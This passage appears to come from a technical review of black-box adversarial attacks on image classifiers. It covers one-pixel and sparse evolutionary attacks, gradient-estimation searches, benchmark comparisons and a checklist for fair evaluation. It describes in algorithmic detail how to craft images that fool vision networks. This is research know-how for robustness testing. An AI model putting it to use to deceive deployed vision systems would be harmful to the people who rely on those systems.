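On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet with 105 photographs and reported a success rate of 16.04%, with an average confidence of 22.91%. The rate matches 17 successes out of 106 slightly better than 17 out of 105. With so few photographs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 24%. The search had the same query limit as on CIFAR-10, although the photographs had about 50 times as many pixels, so a longer run might have succeeded more often.

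They interpret the low confidence as a sign that AlexNet's probabilities had become almost uniform, but it does not show this. The winning label had more than 200 times the 0.1% that a uniform output would give each of the 1,000 classes. AlexNet could easily have split nearly all the probability among four or five labels and given almost none to the rest.

A successful one-pixel attack can leave a bright or dark dot that a person would notice on a plain background, especially in a small picture, because the pixel's colour changes by a large amount. The average change to each colour value was between 123 and 145 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10, and 158 on ImageNet.

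Some pairs of classes were much easier to confuse than others. The search often turned cats into dogs but rarely into automobiles. Most pairs were about equally easy to confuse in both directions, though on the original images ships became airplanes far more often than the reverse. For one dog picture in the altered set, changing a single pixel was enough to make the classifier assign it to any of the other nine classes, each with nearly 100% confidence.

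### Random pixels as a baseline

To test whether evolution helped, Su and colleagues also changed random pixels to random colours. This fooled the all-convolutional network on 49.70% of images, Network in Network on 41.72% and VGG16 on 15.57%. DE did better on all three, with the largest gain on VGG16.

How much of that gain came from selection depends on the number of random tries, which the paper reports inconsistently. One passage describes 100 tries per picture, while another lists 80,000 evaluations for both methods. DE was limited to about 40,000 evaluations, though counting both the 400 parents and the 400 children in each of 100 generations would give 80,000.

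If the random search had only 100 tries, DE used well over 100 times as many queries on average, so any advantage could come from the extra queries rather than a better search method. If it had 80,000, the VGG16 result is strong evidence that evolution searches better than random choice. The smaller number seems more likely, because 80,000 random tries would test an average of nearly 80 colours at every position in a CIFAR-10 picture. Either way, random choice did well enough on two of the networks to show that sensitive pixels were common in the altered images.

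### Three and five pixels

The same encoding can describe several pixels by placing their lists of five numbers end to end. On the altered images, allowing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate on the all-convolutional network from 68.71% to 86.53%. The success rate for one chosen label roughly doubled, to 40.57%. With five pixels, the rates were 86.34% and 44.00%, but the paper is inconsistent about which network these figures describe, so they are weak evidence of how much the last two pixels help.

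A later five-pixel version of the attack also tries to keep the colours close to the original. Its fitness, which the search minimises, is

0.25 × p(y) + 0.75 × C

where p(y) is the probability of the starting label and C is the size of the colour change on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing all confidence in the starting label can improve this score by at most 0.25. If C is the average change divided by 255, a change of more than about 85 steps per colour value therefore always scores worse than leaving the picture alone. Most of the one-pixel attack's successes would probably fail that test.

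With this penalty, changing five pixels fooled the all-convolutional network on 72.29% of pictures, Network in Network on 72.30% and VGG16 on 61.28%. The average change per colour value fell to about 20, 14 and 23 steps, respectively. On AlexNet, the success rate was 31.87% on 250 photographs. These tests also included pictures that the network had misclassified before any pixels were changed, so the figures are not directly comparable with the one-pixel results on correctly classified images.

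The five-pixel experiments also varied the settings that the one-pixel attack had fixed. Raising the difference's scale factor from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the success rate by 1.37 percentage points but made the colour changes about 27% larger. A small scale factor was therefore better for keeping the changes hard to see.

Adding crossover made almost no difference, whether the child took its positions, its colours or both from the candidate it competed with. This makes sense if a colour works only at a particular position. A shade of yellow that works on a dog's ear may do nothing on the grass beside it, and blue may do nothing on the ear. A GA that combines positions and colours from different parents would have the same problem, but one that exchanges whole pixels would not.

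### Removing pixels from a large change

The one-pixel attack fixes the number of pixels and then looks for a wrong label. An alternative is to start with a picture that already has the wrong label and restore as many of its pixels as possible. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduced SparseEvo, an algorithm of this kind that needs only the winning label, not the probabilities.

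For a targeted attack, SparseEvo takes a photograph to alter and a second photograph that already has the target label. Each candidate is a list of bits, one per pixel. A 1 copies the pixel from the second photograph, and a 0 keeps the original pixel. The search therefore does not have to choose colours, and a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture needs only 50,176 bits. For an untargeted attack, SparseEvo replaces the second photograph with a copy of the original that has enough black and white specks to be misclassified.

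If a candidate has the wanted label, its fitness is the L2 size of the change, with smaller values being better. Otherwise the fitness is infinite. The program starts with ten candidates, each of which restores a different random 0.4% of the pixels and still has the wanted label. It then repeats these steps, using one query each time:

1. Pick two candidates other than the best one and mix their bits at random.
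2. Keep a one only where both this mixture and the best candidate have a one.
3. Set a small share of the remaining ones to zero.
4. Query the classifier, and replace the worst candidate if the new one is better.

Suppose a picture has six pixels and the best candidate is 110111, which changes five of them. Mixing 111101 with 101111 might give 101101. The child has a one only where both this mixture and the best candidate have a one, so it is 100101 and changes three pixels. If the mutation then restores one more pixel and the label does not change, the child replaces the worst candidate.

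Vo and colleagues call this step binary differential recombination, but under the published rules it soon stops having any effect. A child can only have ones where the best candidate has them, so every successful child has a smaller change than the best candidate and becomes the new best. After ten successes, these children have replaced the whole starting population, and each child's changed pixels include all of the next child's. Any mixture of two older candidates then includes every pixel the best one changes, so step 2 returns the best candidate.

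From that point, SparseEvo restores random pixels and keeps the result whenever the label stays the same. This would explain why Vo and colleagues found that the population size had little influence, while the mutation rate mattered more. It also means that once the best candidate has lost a useful pixel, no later child can get it back.

The simple procedure still works well. The table compares it with Pointwise, an earlier label-only method that restores one colour value per query, and with PGD0, a white-box attack. The pixel counts are medians, calculated from the published proportions of pixels changed.

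| Attack | Queries for SparseEvo and Pointwise | SparseEvo | Pointwise | PGD0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 500 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 2,000 | 26 | 805 | 72 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 5,000 | 40 | 60 | 25 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | 20,000 | 380 | 50,050 | 310 |

The largest difference is in targeted attacks on ImageNet, where Pointwise had restored almost nothing after 20,000 queries. With each query, SparseEvo restores a fixed share of the pixels that are still changed. At a rate of 0.1%, that is about 50 whole pixels at the start and fewer as the number of changed pixels falls. Vo and colleagues also tried a version of Pointwise that restores several colour values at once. At its best setting, this version still left 35% of the pixels changed on average, compared with 1% for SparseEvo.

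The ImageNet figures in the table are for ResNet-50. Vo and colleagues also attacked the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and neither network was more robust in every test. In an untargeted attack with 5,000 queries and at most 0.2% of the pixels changed, the transformer still classified 35% of pictures correctly, compared with 17% for ResNet-50. In a targeted attack with 10,000 queries and a limit of 2%, the transformer did worse, at 20% compared with 67% for ResNet-50. With 20,000 queries, both figures fell to about 2%.

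### Adding pixels one at a time

Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021), in *EvoBA*, started instead from the untouched picture and added changes until the label changed. Their algorithm needs the winning label and its probability, and uses a single parent with no crossover. In the usual setting, the algorithm picks one random pixel in each generation and creates a group of children, each with a different random colour at that pixel. The child with the lowest probability for the correct label becomes the next parent, even if it scores worse than the old parent.

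Each generation therefore changes about one more pixel, which matches the published averages. On CIFAR-10, EvoBA used an average of 178.56 queries with 30 children per generation, or about six generations. It changed an average of 17.67 colour values, or about six pixels with three values each. The table gives the number of changed pixels.

| Images and network | Children per generation | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean pixels changed |
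|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 10 | 100% | 301 | 29 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 40 | 100% | 894 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 30 | 100% | 179 | 6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15 | 100% | 1,242 | 82 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20 | 100% | 1,413 | 70 |

With more children, each pixel is more likely to get a harmful colour, so the attack needs fewer pixels but more queries. Results for individual ImageNet photographs vary widely around the averages. With 15 children, half of the 50 photographs needed no more than about 730 queries.

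In the one-pixel attack, DE used tens of thousands of queries per picture and failed on about two-thirds or more of the original CIFAR-10 images. EvoBA, tested on a different network, fooled it on all 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in the test with an average of under 200 queries. It could do this because it could keep adding pixels, which makes the problem much easier than changing exactly one.

Ilie and colleagues also tested a random method that changes many pixels at once and starts again after each failure. On CIFAR-10, it fooled the network on 69.5% of pictures, changing about 32 pixels on average. It did better than EvoBA when both had fewer than 112 queries. Evolution was most useful for pictures whose classification random noise could not easily change, and for keeping the number of changed pixels small.

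### Ranking success before size

SparseEvo ranks successful candidates only by the size of the change, while EvoBA ranks all candidates by the classifier's score. *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023) combines these criteria in a method called SA-MOO. Each candidate lists 24 pixel positions for CIFAR-10 images or 150 for ImageNet images. For each of a pixel's three colour values, it stores −1 to make the value fully dark, 0 to leave it unchanged or 1 to make it fully bright. Zeros make the change smaller, and a pixel with three zeros does not change.

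To produce a child, SA-MOO swaps up to 10% of the pixels with another candidate and then moves some pixels to new random positions with new values. The share that moves is 20% in a targeted attack and 40% in an untargeted one. It compares candidates by three rules:

- A candidate that fools the classifier beats one that does not.
- If both fool it, the smaller change wins.
- If neither fools it, the one with the better classifier score wins.

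These rules rank any two candidates unless they tie, so the population does not form a Pareto front of different trade-offs. In targeted attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network, SA-MOO had a success rate of 86.5% with the three rules but only 9% with ordinary Pareto dominance. The population holds just two candidates, and ordinary dominance can fill it with small changes that do not fool the classifier.

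Williams and Li compared SA-MOO with a version of *Sparse-RS* (2020), a random search designed for sparse attacks, after giving Sparse-RS the same three rules. Both methods had 1,000 queries per picture on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet.

| Attack | SA-MOO: success rate | SA-MOO: pixels | Adapted Sparse-RS: success rate | Adapted Sparse-RS: pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 91.5% | 18.9 | 90.1% | 20.3 |
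| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 86.5% | 19.0 | 84.4% | 21.9 |
| ImageNet (MobileNet), any wrong label | 98.2% | 113.4 | 97.7% | 135.1 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), any wrong label | 97.6% | 130.6 | 96.9% | 134.4 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are captioned as results for a network with a random-noise defence. The caption probably swaps the two sets of figures, because the text says that success was slightly lower against that defence, and the other set is the lower one.

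SA-MOO did only slightly better on success rate and number of pixels changed. Its changes also had a smaller L2 size, but the reported average of 40.5 is too large to be a Euclidean length on a 0-to-1 scale, where changing 113 colour pixels can give a length of at most about 18. The comparison may still hold if the same error or unusual scale affects both methods.

Removing crossover made no difference to SA-MOO in tests on two CIFAR-10 networks. With only two candidates, crossover has little variety to combine, and Williams and Li note that mutation does most of the searching. SA-MOO therefore closely resembles the random search it competes with, and much of its advantage over older sparse methods may come from extreme colour values and a good ranking rule.

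### One-pixel and sparse attacks in 2026

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies published since 2017. Differential evolution (DE) is still the most common search method. Most of the studies used small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and only four used a highly varied set of images. The reviewers rated 28 studies as reproducible but found full code repositories for only two.

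Some of the review's summary figures need checking against the original papers. The review lists a success rate of 42% to 71% for DE on "CIFAR-10, ImageNet", but Su and colleagues reported only 16.04% on ImageNet, a figure the review rounds elsewhere. It also repeats the 68% for CIFAR-10 without saying that this came from altered images. Its opening claim that one pixel can reliably cause confident mistakes is much too strong for the original CIFAR-10 images.

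The review also lists about 40% for GAs on CIFAR-10, and 26% to 50% on traffic signs and MNIST for CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns the shape of its random steps. These figures do not show that DE is the best of the three, because the pictures and networks differ. Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking the methods this way, although they describe GAs as less efficient than DE in their own table. A fair comparison would use the same pictures, network and query limit for all three.

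Newer one-pixel methods are mainly designed to reduce running time or the number of queries. Morshed and colleagues describe one that runs 57 times faster than DE but needs partial access to the network, and another that generates small attack programs and needs about a third of DE's queries. A third method identifies critical pixels and fools a CIFAR-10 network on 83% of pictures by changing five pixels, taking about a minute per picture.

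Research on sparse attacks has moved beyond evolution. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) traces a path from evolving single pixels, lines and curves to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which changes to try. It also lists *Brusleattack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024), which returned to classifiers that reveal their scores and used a Bayesian search, which updates its estimate of which pixels matter after each query. SparseEvo is still a reference point for label-only attacks, and *RLGPA* (2026) describes SparseEvo as performing strongly on both CNNs and transformers.

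One-pixel attacks have rarely been tested on transformers. Morshed and colleagues found almost no standardised measurements of these attacks on transformers, or on the image networks inside current models that handle both pictures and text. The SparseEvo results are not one-pixel tests, because those attacks changed dozens or hundreds of pixels.

Another direction is to search for many different adversarial changes to the same picture, because finding one adversarial pixel reveals one weak spot but not whether others exist. Dong and colleagues cite work that evolves deliberately varied adversarial examples to find a network's vulnerable regions. In the five-pixel experiments, successful changes clustered near the middle of the picture, where the main object usually is, but that pattern combines many pictures, and each run kept only its best result. An archive like the one in MAP-Elites, with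 a place for each region of the picture instead of each class, could show how the weak spots are distributed within a single image.

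## Comparing a genetic algorithm with other searches and checking the result

Several of the sparse attacks rely mostly on mutation and gain little from a population or crossover. Whether a genetic algorithm is worth using depends on how well it performs against other searches under the same conditions.

### Why blind search is costly

Suppose the score for a wrong label is a weighted sum of n pixel values, every weight is +1 or −1, and each value can move up or down by one unit. The best change follows the signs of the gradient, raising every value with a positive weight and lowering the rest, which raises the score by n. Choosing each direction at random gets about half of them wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. The score then typically shifts by only the square root of n, and it is as likely to fall as rise.

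A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so random noise typically shifts the score by 55, while a change that follows the signs of the gradient shifts it by 3,072. That is 55 times as much. For an Inception-v3 input, which has 268,203 values, the factor is 518.

Trying more random changes helps very little. The best of 10,000 random changes to a CIFAR-10 image would shift the score by about 213, or 7% of the maximum, and the best of a million would shift it by about 9%.

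A search that starts by changing each of the 3,072 values in a random direction needs selection to reach the full shift. It could reverse one direction at a time and keep each reversal that raises the score. On the linear score, it would reach the full shift after testing each value once.

A GA usually changes many values at once, which works well early in a search but badly later. On CIFAR-10, GenAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, mutated 5% of the values in each child, or about 154. If such a mutation reversed 154 random directions, about half the children would improve while half the directions were right. Once 60% were right, fewer than 1% of the children would improve, although reversing a single direction would still help 40% of the time. The shift would then be about 614, 11 times the typical result of noise but only a fifth of the maximum. These figures are only a guide because GenAttack's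 mutations add random amounts instead of reversing directions, but they show why a search should lower its mutation rate as it progresses.

Real classifiers are not linear, and a label often changes long before the full shift. An easy image may need such a small shift that random noise changes its label, so any search will look good on it.

### Four other searches

ZOO estimates the gradient one value at a time. It raises a value by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and computes

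[f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

where f is the score and all the other values stay fixed. A full gradient for Inception-v3 would take 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore adjusts one randomly chosen value per step, at a cost of two queries. According to Alzantot and colleagues, it also needs a smaller search space and a preference for important values to be practical on large images.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), the method that Ilyas and colleagues used in 2018, change every value at once. NES adds a faint random pattern to the image, then subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two scores. A pattern that raises the score gets a positive weight, and one that lowers it gets a negative weight. With N patterns ξ and a noise scale σ, the estimate is

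gradient ≈ (1 / Nσ) × [sum of f(x + σξ) × ξ]

The search moves the image a short way in the estimated direction, clips it to the limit and draws new patterns. It keeps only one image for the next step, so it can't use crossover.

On the linear CIFAR-10 score, 50 queries would give these average shifts:

| Method | Shift after 50 queries |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise estimates, as in ZOO | 25 |
| Best of 50 random noise images | 125 |
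| Signs of one NES estimate | 221 |
| Signs of the true gradient | 3,072 |

NES is better suited than coordinate-wise estimation to small query budgets. With only enough queries to get 25 signs right, coordinate-wise estimation gives no information about the other 3,047. With the same budget, NES gets each sign right only about 54% of the time, but this slight bias toward the correct sign across all 3,072 values is more useful. With 6,144 queries, coordinate-wise estimation does better because it gets every sign right, while a single NES estimate gets about 84% of them right.

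The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) learns which values to change together. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the search draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the better ones and moves the centre towards their weighted average. It then widens the distribution along the directions that produced good candidates and along the centre's recent path.

CMA-ES has to store how every pair of values in an image varies together, which takes n(n + 1)/2 numbers for an image with n values. That is 307,720 for an MNIST digit, 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 36 billion for an Inception-v3 input. On photographs, researchers therefore evolve a coarse grid or use a diagonal version of CMA-ES, which learns a separate step size for each value and ignores how pairs vary together.

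Square Attack starts from random vertical stripes and tries one random square of colour at a time, keeping it only if it improves the score. Each trial takes one query, and the size of the squares follows a fixed schedule. This random variation and selection make Square Attack an evolutionary algorithm with a population of one and no crossover. Comparing it with a GA mainly tests whether a population and crossover help more than a well-chosen shape of mutation.

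### GenAttack against its rivals

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with two gradient-estimation methods on Inception-v3, reporting each attack at its first success.

| Method | Median queries | Largest change to any value | Per-pixel L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 11,081 | 0.05 | 0.00023 |
| AutoZOOM | 13,099 | 0.75 | 0.00081 |
| NES | 14,737 | 0.05 | 0.00019 |

AutoZOOM changed some pixel values by as much as 191 steps out of 255, compared with 13 for GenAttack. Larger changes made its task easier, but it still used more queries, so GenAttack's advantage would probably have been greater if both had the same limit on changes.

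Under the same limit, GenAttack needed 25% fewer queries than NES, although its changes were about 21% larger in L2 norm. But Ilyas and colleagues had reported a median of 11,550 queries for their own targeted attacks, which would cut the advantage to 4%. GenAttack's median comes from 100 images, and Alzantot and colleagues give no measure of its uncertainty. The table is good evidence that a GA could match the best gradient estimators of 2018, but weak evidence that it was better.

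The advantage over ZOO was much larger. In the same targeted setting, ZOO succeeded on 18% of the images, with a median of 2.6 million queries.

Evolution strategies have since needed fewer queries than GenAttack for the same network, limit and type of attack. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* reports a median of 7,651 queries and a 1.7% failure rate for NES on a coarse grid. It also quotes a 2019 result for CMA-ES of 4,692 queries with no failures. The studies used different images, so the exact ratios aren't reliable, but a method that needs less than half of GenAttack's queries is probably more efficient.

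### Four evolutionary methods on MNIST

In 2019, Luo and colleagues compared a simple GA with three evolution strategies: CMA-ES; parameter-exploring policy gradients (PEPG), which adjust the centre and spread of a distribution; and OpenAI-ES, a close relative of NES. The classifier was a small CNN with 98.9% accuracy, and the target was always the class it ranked second for the original digit. The table gives the average L2 size of the change when the searches had no penalty on size.

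| Method | Population of 25 | Population of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple GA | 1.95 | 1.79 |
| PEPG | 2.12 | 1.77 |
| OpenAI-ES | 1.95 | 1.66 |
| CMA-ES | 1.46 | 1.83 |

CMA-ES made the smallest changes in the table with a population of 25, and Luo and colleagues conclude that it is best. With a population of 100, however, it made the largest changes of the four. They suggest that keeping more candidates added noise to its updates. On CIFAR-10, where they tested only CMA-ES, the larger population gave smaller changes, with an L2 size of 2.83 instead of 3.43.

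Every search ran until it reached its target, so every success rate was 100% by design. Luo and colleagues do not report how many images or queries they used, so CMA-ES could have needed many times more queries than the GA and still come first in this table. The test supports CMA-ES for making small changes with a small population, but it does not show which method needs the fewest queries.

### Consensus-based optimisation

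The weighted average towards which candidates drift in consensus-based optimisation is called the consensus point. If f is now a loss, so that lower is better, the consensus point is

c = [sum of x × exp(−α f(x))] / [sum of exp(−α f(x))]

The constant α sets how strongly the average favours good candidates. If two candidates have losses of 0.5 and 1.0, the better one gets 1.6 times the weight of the other at α = 1 and 148 times at α = 10. Each candidate's random noise is proportional to its distance from c, so the search narrows as the candidates converge.

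*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (June 2025, revised September 2026) links this method to NES. In a variant called consensus hopping, the candidates jump all the way to the consensus point and then scatter with a fixed amount of noise. Each step therefore samples around one point and moves that point towards the better samples, much as in NES.

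The mathematical argument uses the fact that a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances:

f(x + σξ) ≈ f(x) + σ × (gradient · ξ)

NES multiplies this by the pattern ξ and averages over many patterns. The f(x) term vanishes because the patterns average to zero, and the remaining term averages to σ times the gradient. Consensus hopping weights the patterns by exp(−αf), which is also nearly linear over short distances, so its average points along the negative gradient. With suitable settings, each method takes a gradient step of size τ plus an error of order τ^1.5.

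The proof shows that both methods get arbitrarily close to points where the gradient is zero, assuming infinitely many samples, a smooth function and shrinking steps. These points may not be the best solutions, and the proof does not cover GAs. In practice, the two methods behaved almost identically with 50 samples per step. On CIFAR-10, they averaged 1,823 and 1,833 queries.

The original method, with its drifting population, did better than NES on easy tasks but not on the hardest one. The attacks in the next table could change each value by at most 0.05, and the averages exclude failed attacks. The diagonal CMA-ES figures for ImageNet come from the 2019 work.

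| Mean queries | Consensus-based | NES | Diagonal CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 494 | 1,823 | 840 |
| ImageNet (Inception-v3), any wrong label | 417 | 1,388 | 533 |
| ImageNet (Inception-v3), chosen label | 14,478 | 10,164 | 6,768 |

The suggested reason is that images to which the network assigns a chosen wrong label may lie at the edge of the permitted range. An average of points inside the range always falls inside it, so the population is hard to move to the edge. The result was less clear on the other two networks. In targeted attacks on VGG-16, the consensus-based method needed an average of 3,591 queries, compared with 4,662 for NES.

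The consensus study also tested one-pixel attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries for Inception-v3 and VGG-16 and 40,000 for AlexNet. The Cauchy search in the table changes a single candidate with noise that is occasionally very large.

| Success rate, one pixel | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus-based | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
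| Single candidate, Cauchy noise | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Consensus hopping | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| NES | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |

The AlexNet result for differential evolution (DE) is close to the original 16.04% and is based on nearly ten times as many images. DE and the consensus-based method differ by at most four images in 1,000, so this test gives no reason to prefer either.

NES probably did badly because the score changes in jumps as a pixel moves. In this test, positions ran from 0 to 1 across an image at least 224 pixels wide, so one pixel was about 0.004 wide. The study's standard noise scale for NES was 0.001, so most of its samples would land on the same pixel and give no information about where to move. The proof's assumption of a smooth function fails here, and the methods that can make large moves do better.

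Changing the shape of the mutations had a larger effect than most choices of search method. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, a version of the consensus-based method that adjusted the positions and sizes of 50 squares failed on 20.9% of images. When each candidate instead received a new random square at every step, as in Square Attack, the method failed on 1.2%. Square Attack's published failure rate is 0.3%, with an average of 197 queries. The population still made some difference, since in 50 attacks with random squares, candidates that drifted towards the consensus point used fewer queries than candidates that each searched alone.

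### Current rankings

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is the widest comparison of attacks under the same conditions. It implemented 29 query-based attacks in a shared program and ran them on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images.

Among attacks that use the classifier's scores, MCG ranked first, with PRGF close behind. Both also use surrogate models, which are networks the attacker already has and can compute gradients for. Attacks made on a surrogate often partly work on the target, so the search can start with directions that are likely to help. Square Attack was the best random search, and SignHunter was the best method that estimates gradients from queries alone. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient.

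None of these leading attacks is a genetic algorithm. The collection covers methods published from 2017 to 2023, so newer attacks may perform better. Square Attack was still the strongest method in the consensus study's untargeted comparison, published in September 2026.

The best choice also depends on the goal. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that those that estimate gradients tend to be better at making the change as small as possible, while the others tend to do better within a fixed limit on its size, especially an L-infinity limit. They consider efficient random searches such as Square Attack the state of the art for fixed limits, ahead of older general-purpose methods such as GAs. A GA is still easy to write and to adapt to unusual encodings, but Square Attack is the better first choice for making an ordinary small change with few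 queries.

### A 2026 test that favours the genetic algorithm

Zarzecki and Arabas found a more favourable result for GAs in August 2026. They ran seven population methods with a population of 500, up to 500 iterations and a software library's default settings. The table covers CIFAR-10, with each value allowed to change by up to 0.2, or 51 steps out of 255. JADE, SADE and SHADE are versions of DE that adjust their own settings. Grey wolf and INFO are two other population methods.

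| Method | Success, no penalty | First success, no penalty | Success, penalty weight 0.1 | First success, penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 57.14% | 1.0 | 97.40% | 4.2 |
| SHADE | 55.84% | 1.0 | 89.61% | 15.4 |
| JADE | 54.55% | 1.0 | 81.82% | 6.2 |
| Basic DE | 59.74% | 1.0 | 74.03% | 5.4 |
| SADE | 55.84% | 1.0 | 66.23% | 4.8 |
| Grey wolf | 10.39% | 1.0 | 62.34% | 9.4 |
| INFO | 53.25% | 1.0 | 53.25% | 1.0 |

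Zarzecki and Arabas define "first success" as a number of queries, but their figures probably count iterations. Without a penalty, the figure is exactly 1.0 for every method, with no spread. If it counted queries, the first of 500 random candidates would have worked in every successful attack, which is hard to believe. If it counts iterations, at 500 candidates each, the GA's 4.2 would mean roughly 2,100 queries.

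On either reading, evolution contributed almost nothing without the penalty. Every success came from the random starting population or, at most, from one update of it. Grey wolf's low success rate suggests that the successes came after one update, because the method's first step averages the leading candidates, which would cancel much of their noise. Grey wolf's successful changes were only about 60% as large as the GA's. For the other methods, 500 samples of strong noise were enough to fool this classifier on more than half of the images.

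Evolution should then have succeeded on the images where the first iteration failed, but it succeeded on none of them in up to 499 further iterations. GenAttack had succeeded on nearly all its CIFAR-10 images with a quarter of this limit. The classifiers differ, but a complete lack of progress suggests a fault in the search or in how the program recorded its results.

The objective values are also suspicious. With a penalty weight of 100 and a limit of 0.01, the penalty on the size of the change should give random starting noise a score of about −32. Grey wolf's average best score was −54.5, close to the −55.4 expected when every value is at its limit. A search that keeps its best candidate cannot finish below its starting score, so either grey wolf moved toward worse scores or the column is mislabeled.

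Zarzecki and Arabas do not say how many images they attacked. All the CIFAR-10 rates are multiples of 1/77, which suggests 77 images, with the GA succeeding on 75 and basic DE on 57. The ImageNet rates fit 20 images. Zarzecki and Arabas describe 100 runs per image, but rates based on every run would normally fall between these multiples. The tables therefore seem to count each image once, and it is unclear whether one success in 100 runs was enough for an image to count as a success.

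A gap of 18 images out of 77 is too large to dismiss as chance, and the GA may have been the best of the seven at these settings. But on ImageNet, with the same limit and penalty, the GA and basic DE both succeeded on every image. The GA's successful changes on CIFAR-10 had an average strength of 0.112 per value, close to the 0.115 of plain uniform noise at this limit, so the penalty did little to shrink them. Until someone checks the program and repeats the test with tuned settings, the gap is weak evidence that GAs are better than DE.

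The same paper argues that the problem has many local optima, because a simple local search gave different results with different random seeds. That search adds small amounts to random pixels until the label changes, then reduces each amount as far as it can. The order of the pixels would affect the result even for a linear classifier, which has a single smallest change, so the experiment does not establish that the problem has many local optima for a CNN, although this is plausible.

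### A checklist for testing a search

Suya and colleagues show how much an unfair comparison can matter. The ODS-RGF method needed 1,242 queries on average and Square Attack needed 2,317, but ODS-RGF could use four surrogate models while Square Attack had none. The researchers gave Square Attack the same models by first trying adversarial examples made on the surrogates, then running the search only on images where those failed. Square Attack's average fell to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100%.

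The following checks catch the most common errors:

1. Start only from images that the classifier labels correctly. Otherwise, its existing mistakes count as successes. The CIFAR-10 network that GenAttack attacked was 80% accurate, so an untargeted attack that changed nothing would have "succeeded" on 20% of a random sample.

2. Run a noise-only baseline with the same limit and the same number of queries. This catches a search that gets the credit for what random noise can do. The baseline needs the full query budget, because the best of 10,000 random images is much stronger than a single one.

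3. Give every method the same images, limit, query budget and information. A looser limit or a surrogate model can otherwise look like a better algorithm. Rerun the rivals instead of copying their published figures. When the consensus study reran SimBA-DCT, a random search over wave patterns, with the original code, the success rate was 86.9% instead of the published 97.8%. The same study lists an average of 16,800 queries for ZOO in a comparison with a stated limit of 10,000.

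4. Include failures in the query count. An average over successes alone favours a method that solves only easy images. In the one-pixel test on Inception-v3, the Cauchy search averaged 32 queries per success, but 9,571 over all images. Suya and colleagues also recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off, since an early cut-off can penalise a slow starter, and including hard tasks, since methods that all score 100% cannot be ranked.

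5. Repeat the search with several random seeds and report the spread. This catches a lucky run. The choice of images needs a similar check. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images and found little variation in the averages, although results for individual images varied widely. Samples of 20 or 77 images are much less reliable.

6. Round the finished image to whole pixel values from 0 to 255, then query it again. A search that works with decimals can depend on changes too small for an ordinary image file to store. Rounding can also break the limit. A limit of 0.05 is 12.75 steps, so a change at the limit may round to 13, which is slightly too large. The largest safe whole-number change is 12.

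7. Save the image, reload it and classify the file through the normal input process. This catches errors in colour order, scaling or cropping that a test on the array in memory would miss. A lossless format such as PNG keeps the rounded values exactly. JPEG compression changes them, so an image meant for use as a JPEG has to pass the test in that format.

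## Testing classifiers that were built to resist

### Retraining on fooling images

The most direct defence against fooling images is to train the network to recognise them. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images to fool a network, added them to the training data as an extra class, and trained a new network on the expanded data. They then evolved new images to fool the second network.

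On MNIST, they trained a series of 15 networks this way. They first added 6,000 images, about as many as there are of each digit, and then 1,000 each time. By the last network, the extra class had 19,000 of the 79,000 training images, or about a quarter. This did not lastingly lower the median confidence of newly evolved images, which fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh but was above 97% for all the others and 99.15% for the last.

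Nguyen and colleagues trained only one new network on ImageNet, using 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class contains. Median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on real photographs stayed at 42.6%. They suspect that CPPN images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits.

They also showed the new network 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from PicBreeder. It labelled 45 of them as fooling images, although it had never seen CPPN pictures like them. It had therefore partly learned to detect the encoding, whether or not a picture showed a recognisable object. The fall to 11.7% is good evidence that the network resisted new CPPN images from the same search. It is little evidence about evolved static or images made by gradient ascent, which the test did not include.

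In 2025, Gupta and colleagues repeated the retraining with 10,000 fooling images but changed only each network's last layer. The table shows median confidence before and after retraining.

| Network | CPPN | Direct encoding | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% → 84.0% | 99.9% → 99.7% | 96.9% → 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% → 60.1% | 79.5% → 2.6% | 98.0% → 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% → 75.4% | 99.5% → 99.95% | 99.6% → 99.99% |

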